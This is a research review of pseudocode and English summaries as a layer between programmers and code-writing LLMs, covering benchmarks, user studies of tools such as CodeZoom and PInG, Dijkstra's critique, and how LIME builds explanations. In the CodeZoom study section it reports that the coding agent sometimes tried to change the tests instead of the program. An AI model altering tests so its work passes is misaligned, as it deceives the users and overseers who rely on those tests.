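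On 16 Python problems, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the pseudocode than without it. In some of these cases it misinterpreted phrases such as "cumulative sums" (running totals). For writing C++ and Rust, pseudocode from Python solutions helped less than pseudocode from C++ solutions. Python programmers often call a library function for a step, so the pseudocode doesn't explain how to do that step in a language without the function.

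Six experienced developers also wrote pseudocode for 55 of the C++ solutions. The models succeeded 53% of the time with the developers' pseudocode and 62% with DeepSeek-R1's. Wu and colleagues suggest that people and LLMs express themselves differently. The comparison probably favours DeepSeek-R1 slightly, since the researchers had discarded its worst failures. If the difference is real, it matters most for a tool like Huzzah, where people write all the pseudocode.

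All of these programs solve puzzles. Wu and colleagues say they don't know whether pseudocode would help as much with business software, where the method is often simple and the difficulty lies in the company's own rules.

### When the model writes its own pseudocode

A model can also write pseudocode for itself before it writes the code, but then the pseudocode contains only what the model could work out. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Code Generation with Intermediate Languages*, tested this with eleven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of CodeLlama, on 164 problems in five programming languages. The models wrote the code directly, or first wrote a solution in ordinary English, in pseudocode or in another programming language. For models with more than 10 billion parameters, the average success rates were:

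| First step | C++ | Go | Java | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 45.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 32.6% |
| English | 47.9% | 46.1% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 33.8% |
| Pseudocode | 41.1% | 44.2% | 55.9% | 57.1% | 29.2% |

On average across models, English helped slightly in every language, whereas pseudocode helped only in Java. Results differed widely between models. With pseudocode, GPT-4 gained 6.7 percentage points in Java and 3.0 in Python but lost 13.4 in C++ and 14.6 in Rust.

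When the first step was a program in another language, its correctness was only weakly related to the correctness of the final code. Deng and colleagues suggest that the benefit, where there was one, came from having the model write out some reasoning first. Another of their experiments supports this: GPT-4's success rate in Rust rose by 20.1 points when they showed it its own answer and repeated the request without asking for corrections. However, the GPT models did 21.6% better on average when the researchers supplied a correct solution in another programming language than when the models wrote it themselves. This agrees with PseudoEval, where the pseudocode also came from working programs.

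*Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026), a more recent benchmark, reports a clearer benefit, but its design makes the cause hard to identify. It contains 300 Python tasks based on Stack Overflow questions, such as filtering records or calculating payments. The researchers planned to compare three inputs (the problem alone, the pseudocode alone, and both together) but report no separate results for them. Instead, they compare Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writing code directly with a pipeline in which the same model writes pseudocode, then code, then tests, and runs the tests. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and the pipeline averaged 4.78 against 4.31 for direct generation.

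The tests may account for some of that gain. GPT-5's six criteria also included how closely the code followed the pseudocode, which favours a system that works from pseudocode. Code with high scores could still fail tests. In a sample that people evaluated, the code for hard tasks received 4.69 out of 5 for correctness but passed only 71% of the tests, compared with 86% for medium tasks and 97% for easy ones.

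### Pseudocode between two programming languages

Translating a program from one programming language to another is a closer match for the editing tools, because a working program already exists. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?*, set five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, 9,690 translation tasks across six languages. Each model either translated the code directly or summarised it as pseudocode and wrote the new program from that. A task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed all the tests:

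| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 92.1% | 82.9% | 62.0% |
| Pseudocode only | 86.3% | 73.9% | 51.9% |
| Pseudocode with the original code | 92.7% | 83.6% | 63.7% |
| Five direct attempts, five with pseudocode and code | 95.9% | 89.1% | 70.5% |

Translating from pseudocode alone worked worse than direct translation, and the gap grew as tasks got harder. Adding the original code to the prompt made up for the loss. This supports the design of CodeZoom and Finish Changes, which both give the LLM the existing code along with the edited description. Combining pseudocode-based and direct translation worked best because they failed on different tasks.

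In one case, translating through pseudocode avoided an error that direct translation from Python to Java had made. The Python program replaced every number in a list with the smaller of itself and its neighbour, all at once. The direct translation changed the numbers one by one, so later comparisons used numbers that had already changed. The pseudocode called for "a new array", and the Java program the model wrote from it was correct. Pseudocode helped most when the new language was stricter than the old one, as in translation from Python to Rust.

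Chen and colleagues also examined 100 tasks in which direct translation succeeded and translation using pseudocode failed. In 66% of them the pseudocode was wrong about what the program did. In 27% it left out something necessary, such as a data type, and in 17% it was ambiguous. A task could have more than one of these problems. One ambiguous line was "for i from 0 to length of nums". The original loop stopped just before the length of the list, but the model's loop included the length and so ran one position past the end. Another line was "a + integer division of (k - 1) by a - 1". The original program divided by `a` and then subtracted one, but the new one divided by `a - 1`. Including the original code did not prevent such errors.

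When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the pseudocode instead, the pseudocode-only method's scores rose to 93.4%, 83.9% and 63.4%, slightly ahead of direct translation. Better pseudocode therefore removed most of the disadvantage. The mixed method also depends on picking out a correct attempt, which users can do in translation by comparing the new program's outputs with the old one's. A user who edits pseudocode to add a feature has no earlier program with that feature to compare against.

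Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, was the newest model to write code in any of these pseudocode experiments, and most of the others were much weaker. Current models probably succeed more often. A stronger model still has to guess at an omitted data type or an unclear boundary, though its guesses may be better.

### What happens over many rounds

People who use these tools edit the same program repeatedly. If each round comes out right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never repaired, as in Ba and colleagues' example, the chance that *n* rounds are all right is *p*ⁿ. With their hypothetical 95%, this gives

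0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A tool would need to get each round right about 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance of getting through twenty rounds without an error.

SPoC provides a rough check on the independence assumption, using lines instead of rounds. If each line independently had an 84–87% chance of being right, a program of average length (14.7 lines) would be entirely right only 8–13% of the time. The actual figures were 18.2% and 32.0%. Some of the difference arises because programs vary in length and short ones are easier to get entirely right. Errors probably also cluster in difficult programs, leaving more of the others error-free. If editing works the same way, 0.36 is too pessimistic as an average over many projects, but someone with a difficult project could do much worse.

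Tests and review change the calculation more, because they lead to repairs. Suppose they catch four out of five errors before the next round and every repair is correct. The chance that a round leaves an error falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the chance that all twenty rounds are correct rises to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. Tests also make the rounds depend on each other. After the twelfth round, for example, the shop owner can rerun a test from the third to check whether a later edit has undone earlier work.

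These benefits depend on the tests catching errors that the LLM actually makes. A compiler catches fewer of them than it did in SPoC. In Wu and colleagues' sample of 55 tasks, 86% of the C++ programs that models wrote from DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode compiled, but only 62% passed the tests, so nearly two thirds of the failed programs had compiled. Tests that an LLM writes from the same pseudocode may also contain the same misreading as its code. If it interprets "valid" as "above zero", its test may treat a rating of 600 as valid. The shop owner could catch this by working out a few averages by hand and comparing them with the program's.

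### Dijkstra's case against natural language

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to programming in ordinary language long before LLMs. His essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* is undated but mentions a report from 1977. He was answering people who blamed the difficulty of programming on formal notation and hoped for machines that would accept instructions in English or Dutch.

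Dijkstra replied that such a machine would not necessarily make life easier for its users. Changing how people and machines communicate can change the total amount of work, because communication itself takes work, and a bad choice can leave both sides with more to do. He also argued that formal notation protects its users, because a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, and these exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He wrote that the naturalness people see in their native language is the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". Programming languages had already turned many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers.

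Dijkstra suspected that machines that took instructions in ordinary language would be as difficult to build as to use. The first half of that prediction is out of date, since LLMs often produce working programs from English. His warning that ordinary language can hide nonsense has held up better. For example, "from 0 to length of nums" looks clear but doesn't specify whether the loop includes the final value, the length itself.

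One reply to Dijkstra is that pseudocode need not be entirely informal. A small grammar for control flow, such as CodeZoom's, removes one real source of ambiguity, and a simple program could check that every brace has a partner. But this loop also satisfies the grammar:

```
for (i from 0 to length of nums) {
    add the number at position i to the total;
}
```

The braces specify which step the program repeats, but not how many times, what type the total has, or what happens if the list contains text. A larger grammar could require exact boundaries, types and arithmetic, but its users would then have to learn most of what a programming language requires. Dijkstra similarly guessed that if people had been able to instruct computers only in their native languages, computer science would have consisted mainly of working out how to get from those languages to a well-defined formal system.

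## What users understand and control when they work through pseudocode

The experiments on translating pseudocode measured how often models write correct code, not what people gain from reading and editing the pseudocode. Ba and colleagues built CodeZoom to help programmers understand a program and control how it works, but programmers can have correct code without being able to do either. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. One developer could not explain a solution that passed 112 of 136 tests, while another explained their solution well although it passed only 31.

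### Claude Code with and without pseudocode

Ba and colleagues tested CodeZoom with 26 master's students in computer science and related subjects at two universities. Nearly all had programmed for at least three years, and most used LLM tools daily or weekly. Each student worked with Claude Code alone and with CodeZoom on top of Claude Code, and half started with each setup. Both setups ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any difference should come from the pseudocode and the navigation files.

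The students did the same two tasks with each tool. In one, they built the game 2048 from scratch to match a finished copy. In the other, they added a pair of default settings to InstructLab, an open-source framework for training existing LLMs further. These defaults would apply unless the user chose other models on the command line. The 2048 task mainly tests whether people can direct the design of a new program, and the InstructLab task whether they can find their way around a large program that somebody else wrote. A session lasted an hour, including a tutorial and surveys, so the students had less than 15 minutes for each task with each tool.

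| Measure | Claude Code alone | CodeZoom |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.35 | 5.50 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 3 of 32 | 18 of 32 |
| Success rate on the InstructLab task | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 71.3 | 69.0 |
| Overall workload (0 to 100) | 27.7 | 32.1 |

Twenty students rated their understanding higher with CodeZoom, two rated it higher with Claude Code, and four gave equal ratings. Ba and colleagues had registered this comparison as their main hypothesis before they collected any data.

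The small differences in usability and overall workload could easily be due to chance. However, the students reported a higher load with CodeZoom on three of the six workload scales, with clearly more effort and somewhat more mental and physical demand. Physical demand was low with both tools.

### What the comprehension questions tested

The comprehension questions are a useful check on the ratings because people often overestimate how well they understand something. One question was which algorithm chose the computer's moves in the student's own version of 2048. The other was where the original version of InstructLab looked for the "student model" if the user had not named one. Sixteen students answered both questions after using each tool, giving 32 answers per tool.

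Each question had eight options, so random guessing would get about four of 32 answers right. With Claude Code alone, the students got three right. They did no better than chance on these two points, even though they had just built a game and changed an existing program. With CodeZoom, they did far better than chance but still got 14 answers wrong.

Two questions test only a small part of what it means to understand a program, and the one about 2048 suits CodeZoom particularly well. Ba and colleagues observed that students often zoomed in on the line about automatic play to see how the program chose a move, and the expanded lines could name the algorithm. A student using Claude Code alone could have asked the agent the same thing. The result therefore shows what people learned when nobody told them what to look for, which matters in practice, but it doesn't show that people learn more from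 pseudocode than from asking the agent directly.

Ba and colleagues added the questions after the first week, so only 16 students answered them. They decided how to analyze the answers before collecting them, and they describe the result as exploratory.

Students did the same tasks twice and knew more about them the second time, which could also have affected the results. Repetition does not explain the gap between the tools, though, because the gap remained when Ba and colleagues compared only the first tool each student used. In that comparison, self-rated understanding was 5.69 with CodeZoom and 3.54 with Claude Code, and the average scores on the questions correspond to 10 correct answers out of 16 with CodeZoom and 1 out of 16 with Claude Code.

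The same averages imply that the eight students who started with CodeZoom got only 2 of 16 answers right when they switched to Claude Code. The InstructLab question had the same answer both times. If more than two of these students had learned that answer from CodeZoom, some of them failed to give it again within the hour. The study included no later test of how long the understanding lasted.

The students also tried the new tool in front of the people who made it, which may have encouraged generous ratings. This is less of a concern for the comprehension questions, such as which algorithm a game uses, because wanting to please the researchers wouldn't help students answer them correctly.

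### Reading explanations and doing the work

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of understanding among people who used a coding agent. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Some used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own program without looking at it, apart from snippets shown in some questions.

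The agent's users built the game faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on the questions. When they then had to add features without the agent, their better starting code gave them little advantage. They knew they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent. The low scores with Claude Code alone in the CodeZoom study are consistent with these results.

Balepur and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that extra English is enough to help users understand the code. The six users who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% among users who pasted in the task's requirements and 74% among those who restated the requirements in programming terms. Users whose code contained a larger share of comments also tended to understand it less. These are correlations among 27 people, and someone may ask for an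 explanation because they are already confused. Still, the results suggest that people learn more by working with a description than by receiving one.

This may help explain CodeZoom's results. Its users had to choose a file, decide which line to expand and check what the agent had written. The extra effort they reported may be part of why they learned more, so a version of CodeZoom that removed the effort could also remove some of the benefit. Nobody has tested this. CodeZoom's effect on understanding is large and remains after the obvious checks, but it comes from one short study of students that measured understanding with two factual questions.

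### Feeling in control and editing by hand

Ba and colleagues first asked ten students whether they felt in control of design decisions with CodeZoom, "as opposed to having Claude make all decisions for me". All ten agreed, but the question was biased because it implied that Claude Code leaves its user no decisions. Ba and colleagues noticed this and instead asked the other 16 students to choose a point on a scale between the two tools. Of these, 15 felt more in control with CodeZoom.

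Even the better question measures only how the students felt. Ba and colleagues did not count how many design decisions the students made themselves or check whether the finished programs followed those decisions.

In written comments, the students said they liked reading pseudocode more than editing it. About 21 of the 26 were favourable overall, and 15 said that translating code into pseudocode helped them understand it. But nine criticised the revision process, mainly because editing by hand felt slower than talking to the model. One called it "cumbersome compared to Claude's fast iteration". Students asked for better ways to edit the pseudocode through prompts and for automatic updates between the pseudocode and the code. Two or three doubted the idea itself; one preferred to read the code, and another would rather have worked from a specification. The complaint about editing is a bigger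 problem for Huzzah, which depends on handwritten pseudocode.

*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2025) found the same reluctance among 20 experienced developers. The tool it describes shows an English summary of a piece of code. The developer types an instruction, and the tool proposes a change to the summary with the insertions and deletions marked. The developer can correct the proposal before the model changes any code. For comparison, the developers also used a simpler version, in which they had to edit the summary by hand or give the model a direct instruction.

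Participants largely ignored the summary in the simpler version, making 95 of 111 changes by direct instruction, but they made 72 of 104 changes through the summary in NaturalEdit. They also felt more in control with NaturalEdit, giving it a median rating of 6 out of 7 compared with 5, and rated their understanding of the code higher. They took about the same time with both versions.

The proposed summary sometimes let developers see a decision before it was implemented in code. When one developer asked for the "best" value of a score, the summary changed this to "highest", which made the model's interpretation explicit. In another case, the summary showed that the tool would use a fixed list of month names, when the developer wanted a general rule for formatting dates.

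However, in 58 of the 79 cases in which developers sent an edited summary to the model, they approved the tool's proposed wording without changing it. They may have done so because the proposals were right or because they hadn't read them closely, and the counts don't show which. For changes to a program's appearance, several developers preferred to skip the summary and look at the result on the screen.

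### A description that also works as a command

The people in these studies could read code if they had to, but users of the Excel add-in that Liu, Sarkar and colleagues built for *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) never see any. The user types a request, OpenAI's Codex model writes Python code for it, and the add-in runs the code and shows the result. The user can phrase a request in countless ways, but only some of them lead the model to the right program. Liu and colleagues call the problem of choosing the right words and level of detail "abstraction matching".

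Grounded abstraction matching translates the generated code back into English steps that the user can edit and resubmit. In one example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with each person's hours in space and a comma-separated list of missions. She asks the add-in to "calculate average mission length", and some cells come out empty. The add-in shows her one step that creates a column for the result and another that divides the hours in space by "count 'STS' from column 'Missions'".

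Codex's program counts missions by counting the letters "STS", which appear in the names of Space Shuttle missions but not in a name such as "Apollo 11". For an astronaut with no Shuttle missions, the program divides by zero and leaves the cell empty. The journalist edits the second step to count the commas and add one instead, which gives the right number of missions.

The steps also show an error that is hard to see in the spreadsheet. One astronaut in the example spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, only one of which has "STS" in its name. The faulty program would give his average as 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. That number looks ordinary, so the journalist might never have questioned it without the empty cells elsewhere.

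Liu and colleagues distinguish these steps from an explanation, which needs only to help the reader and so can be a diagram or a loose summary. Their steps must also work as a command, meaning that the add-in should do the same thing again if the user submits them unchanged. The steps therefore cannot be too vague about details that affect the result. For example, "divide each astronaut's hours by the number of missions" might pass as an explanation of the faulty program, but it would fail as a command for reproducing that program because Codex could reasonably count the missions in some other way.

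The wording of the pseudocode has to suit both users and the model, which requires compromises. "String" is the usual programming term for a piece of text and guides the model well, but most spreadsheet users don't know it, so Liu and colleagues chose "text" after checking that the model interpreted it correctly. Python counts positions in a list from zero, so the add-in adds one to a position before showing it to the user and subtracts one before sending it back to the model.

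The add-in writes the steps with fixed rules instead of an LLM, which keeps the wording consistent. To test the steps, Liu and colleagues submitted them unchanged and compared each new program's output with the original's. They used 126 queries based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and 191 from participants in their study. The outputs matched about 85% of the time in both sets, so a user who changed nothing could still get a different result in roughly one case in seven.

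### What the spreadsheet users gained

Liu and colleagues gave the add-in to 12 people and a comparison version to another 12. The comparison version gave general advice, such as to break the task into steps and to specify the kind of result, instead of translating the code back into English. Everyone completed all three of their tasks, including the one about astronauts.

The translated steps brought no clear benefit on the usual measures. People who had them took about 33 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. On the last task, they needed an average of 4.5 queries to reach a solution, compared with 2.4 for the others. Both groups gave similar ratings for usability and workload.

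The groups differed in how they recovered from errors. Those who saw the steps could tell more easily when the model had completed part of a task, and they built on that part instead of discarding it. They moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group. One participant had to count how often New Orleans had won the Super Bowl. She saw from the steps that the program had searched the host city column, and redirected it to the winner column. Participants also copied the wording of the steps in later requests.

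Liu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in how the groups rewrote requests, but the test calls for some caution because it treats the rewrites as independent, although the same people made many of them. The two researchers who classified the rewrites also agreed on only 57% of them before discussing their disagreements. Participants said that the steps made them more confident in the results, which is useful only if the results are correct.

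The steps seem to have helped people see where to intervene, which is an important part of control, but they did not help people finish sooner or solve more tasks. More than half of the participants were at least moderately experienced programmers, so the benefit for people who cannot program is uncertain.

### Correct programs

In the CodeZoom study, success on the InstructLab task rose from 0.59 to 0.89. Ba and colleagues judged success against the project's own tests and version of the feature. They did not score the 2048 games because they had no automatic way to compare them with the finished copy. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the published rates do not match whole numbers of successes among 26 students, though they would fit 16 and 24 successes among 27.

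Claude Code often failed by changing the wrong files. InstructLab's several layers of configuration make the relevant file hard to find, and the agent sometimes tried to change the tests instead of the program. This suggests that CodeZoom's navigation files may account for much of the improvement. The students always had both navigation files and editable pseudocode, so the study cannot separate their effects.

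In *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding*, Di and Zhang (2025) tested editing more directly. Their tool, PInG, writes an English comment for nearly every statement in a program. When a comment describes the wrong step, the user edits it, and a model rewrites the program from that point on.

In one example, a program was supposed to add up the digits of a number's binary form. For 1000, which is 1111101000 in binary, the sum is 6, but the generated program added the decimal digits and got 1. The comment on the faulty statement read "Convert N to a string". The user changed it to an instruction to convert N to binary and remove the prefix that Python adds. The model then supplied the Python functions for this, so the user didn't need to know them.

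Di and another programmer first tried this on programs that had failed their tests. They found the faulty statements and edited the comments, checking each other's work. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python puzzles, one round of edits raised the success rate of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 46.3% to 63.4%, and that of DeepSeek Coder, a stronger model, from 74.4% to 79.9%. These gains came from careful edits by people who already knew that the programs were wrong, which ordinary users often don't know.

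Di and Zhang then recruited ten professional developers and two graduate students. Each person used PInG, GitHub Copilot and Multi-Turn on three different tasks, with 20 minutes for each. Multi-Turn builds a program from a series of instructions but does not let the user refine code it has already generated.

| Tool | Solved the task | Average time | Median confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
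| PInG | 10 of 12 | 14.7 minutes | 6 |
| GitHub Copilot | 8 of 12 | 16.4 minutes | 5 |
| Multi-Turn | 3 of 12 | 19.0 minutes | 2 |

Compared with Copilot, PInG raised the success rate by 16.7 percentage points and cut the average time by 10.5%. The paper's abstract mistakenly swaps these two numbers. Only two more people succeeded with PInG than with Copilot, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the differences in workload between the two tools were not statistically significant. PInG's advantage over Multi-Turn is much larger, but Multi-Turn is a weak baseline because it cannot revise its own code.

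Most participants wrote no tests while they worked and used the comments to check the code, which was risky. In a sample of 385 of the tool's comments, Di and Zhang found that 72% were fully correct, 12% left something out and 16% contained wrong information. A wrong comment can hide a faulty statement or lead the user to "correct" a sound one, so the users' greater confidence could be misplaced.

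Developers also got 95.0% of their work right with NaturalEdit, compared with 81.7% with the simpler version. Tang and colleagues report no statistical test of this difference, and they did not compare NaturalEdit with an ordinary coding agent. All three tools improved correctness in their makers' own studies, so the benefit is plausible. But none of the studies shows that editing the English caused the improvement, rather than better navigation or closer attention to the code.

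### Whether better models will remove the need

Ba and colleagues argue that programmers will still need a layer such as CodeZoom when models write much better code. Even a model with perfect coding skills would have no information about what a user wants beyond what the user has communicated, and one English instruction can fit many programs that behave differently in unusual cases. They add that better models could make misunderstandings harder to notice, because the wrong program will look more convincing. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that the problem of phrasing requests will persist, because people will use better models for more complex and riskier work.

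This is a good argument for giving users some way to express and check their decisions, but it does not show that they need pseudocode to do so. An agent could ask questions, propose a plan or write tests for the user to approve. Ba and colleagues compared CodeZoom only with Claude Code as the students chose to use it, and they acknowledge that the size of the benefit may change with future models.

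Adding a layer of English can also make the code worse. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 change Python programs, either directly from an instruction or by revising a summary first. Going through the summary lowered the success rate by 1.92% on average and by 8.98% in the worst case. Most of the errors arose because the summary simplified or omitted something important, such as a boundary condition. The summary lowered the success rate by 4.45% when instructions were detailed and raised it by 0.48%, too little to mean much, when they were brief and vague. A user who can already say exactly what they want may therefore get more correct code without the extra layer.

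Di and Zhang's results also suggest that editing may fix a smaller share of errors as models improve. One round of edits fixed about a third of code-davinci-002's failures on HumanEval but only about a fifth of DeepSeek Coder's. The stronger model had presumably solved the easier problems already, so its remaining errors were harder to fix by changing a comment.

Better models will still not settle every choice. The shop owner's request alone doesn't determine whether zero-star ratings should count. Answering a question from the model would take the owner less time than reading a page of pseudocode, but the model can only produce that question if it detects that there is a choice to make. Pseudocode gives the owner a chance to find choices that the model made without their input.

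## How LIME explains one prediction with a simple model

LIME builds its short list of weights from a black-box model's outputs on thousands of altered inputs, because the model has no readable code to summarise.

### The procedure

Suppose that the shop owner uses a sentiment model, which gives each customer review a score from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). In CodeZoom's notation, LIME's procedure for explaining one score looks roughly like this:

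```
GOAL: explain the model's score for one review;
Dependencies: the sentiment model;
STEPS:
list the distinct words in the review;
for (each of 5000 samples) {
    choose at random how many words to remove, and which ones;
    get the model's score for the shortened review;
    give the sample a weight according to how close it is to the full review;
}
choose the few words that best account for the scores;
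fit a linear model to the scores, using only those words;
return the linear model's coefficient for each word;
```

LIME uses the words as interpretable features, which are parts of the input that a person can recognise. The sentiment model may convert each word into hundreds of numbers, but LIME doesn't use these. It records each shortened review as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each word kept and a zero for each word removed. The sentiment model receives the shortened review as ordinary text.

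*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software removes words to create samples. When LIME removes a word, it removes every occurrence, so a review that contains "good" ten times loses all ten. LIME picks the number of distinct words to remove at random, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. On average, a sample therefore lacks slightly more than half of the review's distinct words, and many samples are fragments that no customer would write.

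LIME also needs the model to output a number, not just a category. For a classifier, it uses the probability of one category, and if there are several categories, it explains each one separately.

### What the linear model minimises

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input *x* as the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the black-box model, and LIME chooses *g* from a family of readable models, such as linear models or small decision trees. L measures how badly *g* approximates *f* near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. A more complicated *g* can usually approximate *f* better, so reducing one term tends to increase the other.

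For linear models, L is the weighted squared error

L = sum over all samples *z* of π_x(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²,

where *z* is the shortened review and *z*′ is its row of ones and zeros. Squaring makes an error of 0.2 count as much as four errors of 0.1. The factor π_x(*z*) is the sample's weight:

π_x(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

*D* is the distance between the sample and the original input. The weight is 1 at distance zero and falls towards zero as the distance grows, at a rate set by the kernel width σ. A small σ gives most of the weight to samples that closely resemble the original, while a very large σ weights all samples almost equally.

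For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit *g* to *K* words by setting Ω to zero if *g* uses at most *K* words and to infinity otherwise. In their experiments *K* was 6 or 10. Trying every combination of words is impractical, since a review with 50 distinct words has about 10 billion combinations of ten. They instead select the words with Lasso, a method that penalises large coefficients in a linear model and sets many of them to exactly zero. They relax the penalty until *K* words have non-zero coefficients. A weighted least-squares fit without the penalty then gives those words their final coefficients.

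The word "close" in the pseudocode leaves out the choice of σ, much as "valid" left out a test in the ratings function. Mardaoui and Garreau write the weight with 2ν² in place of σ², and the default value of ν for text is 0.25. With this default, their formula gives a weight of about 0.50 to a sample that has lost half of its distinct words and about 0.14 to one that has lost three quarters. They know of no principled way to choose ν and find the default unsatisfactory.

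### How "good" can count against a review

A two-word review is enough to show why the width matters. Suppose that a customer writes "not good", and the sentiment model gives these scores:

| Text | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.1 | 1 |
| "good" | 0.9 | *a* |
| "not" | 0.3 | *a* |
| (empty) | 0.5 | *a*² |

The number *a* stands for the width of the neighbourhood. If *a* is 1, all four texts count equally, and if *a* is small, the fit depends mostly on the full review and its closest variants. The linear model has a constant and one coefficient for each word. Without any penalty on their size, weighted least squares gives

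coefficient of "not" = −0.8 + 0.6*a*/(1 + *a*),

coefficient of "good" = −0.2 + 0.6*a*/(1 + *a*).

The table below adds a weighted version of the R² measure that Eshbaugh used, where 1 means perfect agreement with the black box:

| *a* | "not" | "good" | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | +0.10 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | −0.68 | −0.08 | 0.89 |

For the same sentiment model, LIME could report that "good" raises the score, lowers it or has no effect, depending on the neighbourhood.

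The cause is an interaction between the words, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Without "not", adding "good" raises the score by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. With "not" present, adding "good" lowers it by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1. A linear model has room for only one number, so it averages the two effects:

coefficient of "good" = (−0.2 + *a* · 0.4) / (1 + *a*).

A smaller *a* gives more influence to the effect "good" has when "not" is present. "Not" also has two effects, −0.8 with "good" and −0.2 without it. Both are negative, so its coefficient stays negative at every width.

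None of the three fits correctly predicts how much the score will change if someone deletes "good" from the review. With *a* equal to 1, the coefficient implies that the score will fall by 0.10, but it rises by 0.2. With *a* equal to 0.25, the coefficient correctly implies a rise, but of only 0.08. This narrow neighbourhood has the highest R² and may suit someone who wants to know about this review, but its negative coefficient would mislead someone who wants to know how the model usually treats "good".

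A surrogate could match all four scores exactly if it had another feature, with a coefficient of −0.6, that equals one only when both words are present. But a review of 50 distinct words has 1,225 pairs, and a list that included them all would no longer be short. Pseudocode can express the same interaction with an "if", and so can decision trees and rules, as the next section explains.

LIME's random sampling also affects the coefficients, because a text that it draws twice as often counts twice as much. A similar change of sign still occurs in practice. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document against ν. The coefficient was negative when ν was about 0.1 and positive when ν was above 0.2.

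If a model added a fixed amount for each word, an unpenalised fit that included all the words would return those amounts at every width. So if a word's amount in such a fit changes sign between widths, and the change is too large to be sampling noise, the model is doing something more complicated. Checking for this takes little computation, because refitting with another width needs new sample weights but no new queries to the model.

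### Images

For an image, the interpretable features are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME switches a superpixel off by painting it grey. The rest of the procedure is the same, and the explanation usually shows the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to Inception, an image classifier from Google. Inception had labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and the ten superpixels that LIME selected for "electric guitar" included the fretboard. Both kinds of guitar have a fretboard, so the mistake was understandable. The researchers suggest that an explanation like this can increase trust in a classifier even when its answer is wrong.

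LIME's running time depends mostly on how long the model takes to make each prediction. On a laptop in 2016, LIME explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds with 5,000 samples, but explaining a prediction from the Inception network took about ten minutes.

The choice of features also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of superpixels can represent it. LIME would still return weighted superpixels, though readers could recognize the problem if they knew that the simple model fit the samples poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating this fit and showing it next to the explanation.

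*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) compares LIME with integrated gradients, a method that measures how sensitive a model's output is to each pixel as the picture changes gradually from blank to the original. For models whose output changes smoothly, a superpixel's LIME coefficient is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. This agreement is reassuring because LIME needs only the model's outputs, while integrated gradients need access to its internal calculations.

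### Tables

LIME can switch off a feature in text by deleting a word, but it needs another method for tables. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software handles numeric columns.

LIME divides each column into four bins, each containing a quarter of the data. For a house of 90 square metres, the interpretable feature might be "area between 80 and 110". LIME then makes up new rows by picking one of the four bins at random for each column and drawing a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. The feature is on if the new value falls in the same bin as the original and off otherwise. The fitted coefficient therefore applies to a range of values, not to the whole column. In an example with Boston housing data, the explanation showed that a low value in one column had raised the predicted price.

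LIME draws each column separately, so the made-up rows don't preserve relationships between columns. A row could describe a very small house with nine bedrooms. The black box still returns a price for it, and that price influences the explanation even though the model's training data may contain no similar house.

The neighbourhood is also wider than the word "local" suggests. In a table with ten columns, the chance that a new row matches the original in every bin is about one in a million (1/4¹⁰), so a typical set of 5,000 samples contains no such row. The weights do little to correct this. Garreau and von Luxburg give the weight as exp(−*m*/(2ν²)), where *m* is the number of columns where the row's bin differs from the original's, and the default ν as √(0.75*d*), where *d* is the number of columns. So a row that differs in every column still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51.

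Other researchers have adapted LIME to more kinds of data. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites versions for networks of connected items and for health risks that change over time.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME uses random samples, so two runs on the same prediction give slightly different coefficients. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients approach fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg derived formulas for these values to check whether LIME gives sensible explanations of models that people already understand. If it failed on those, there would be little reason to trust it on a large neural network.

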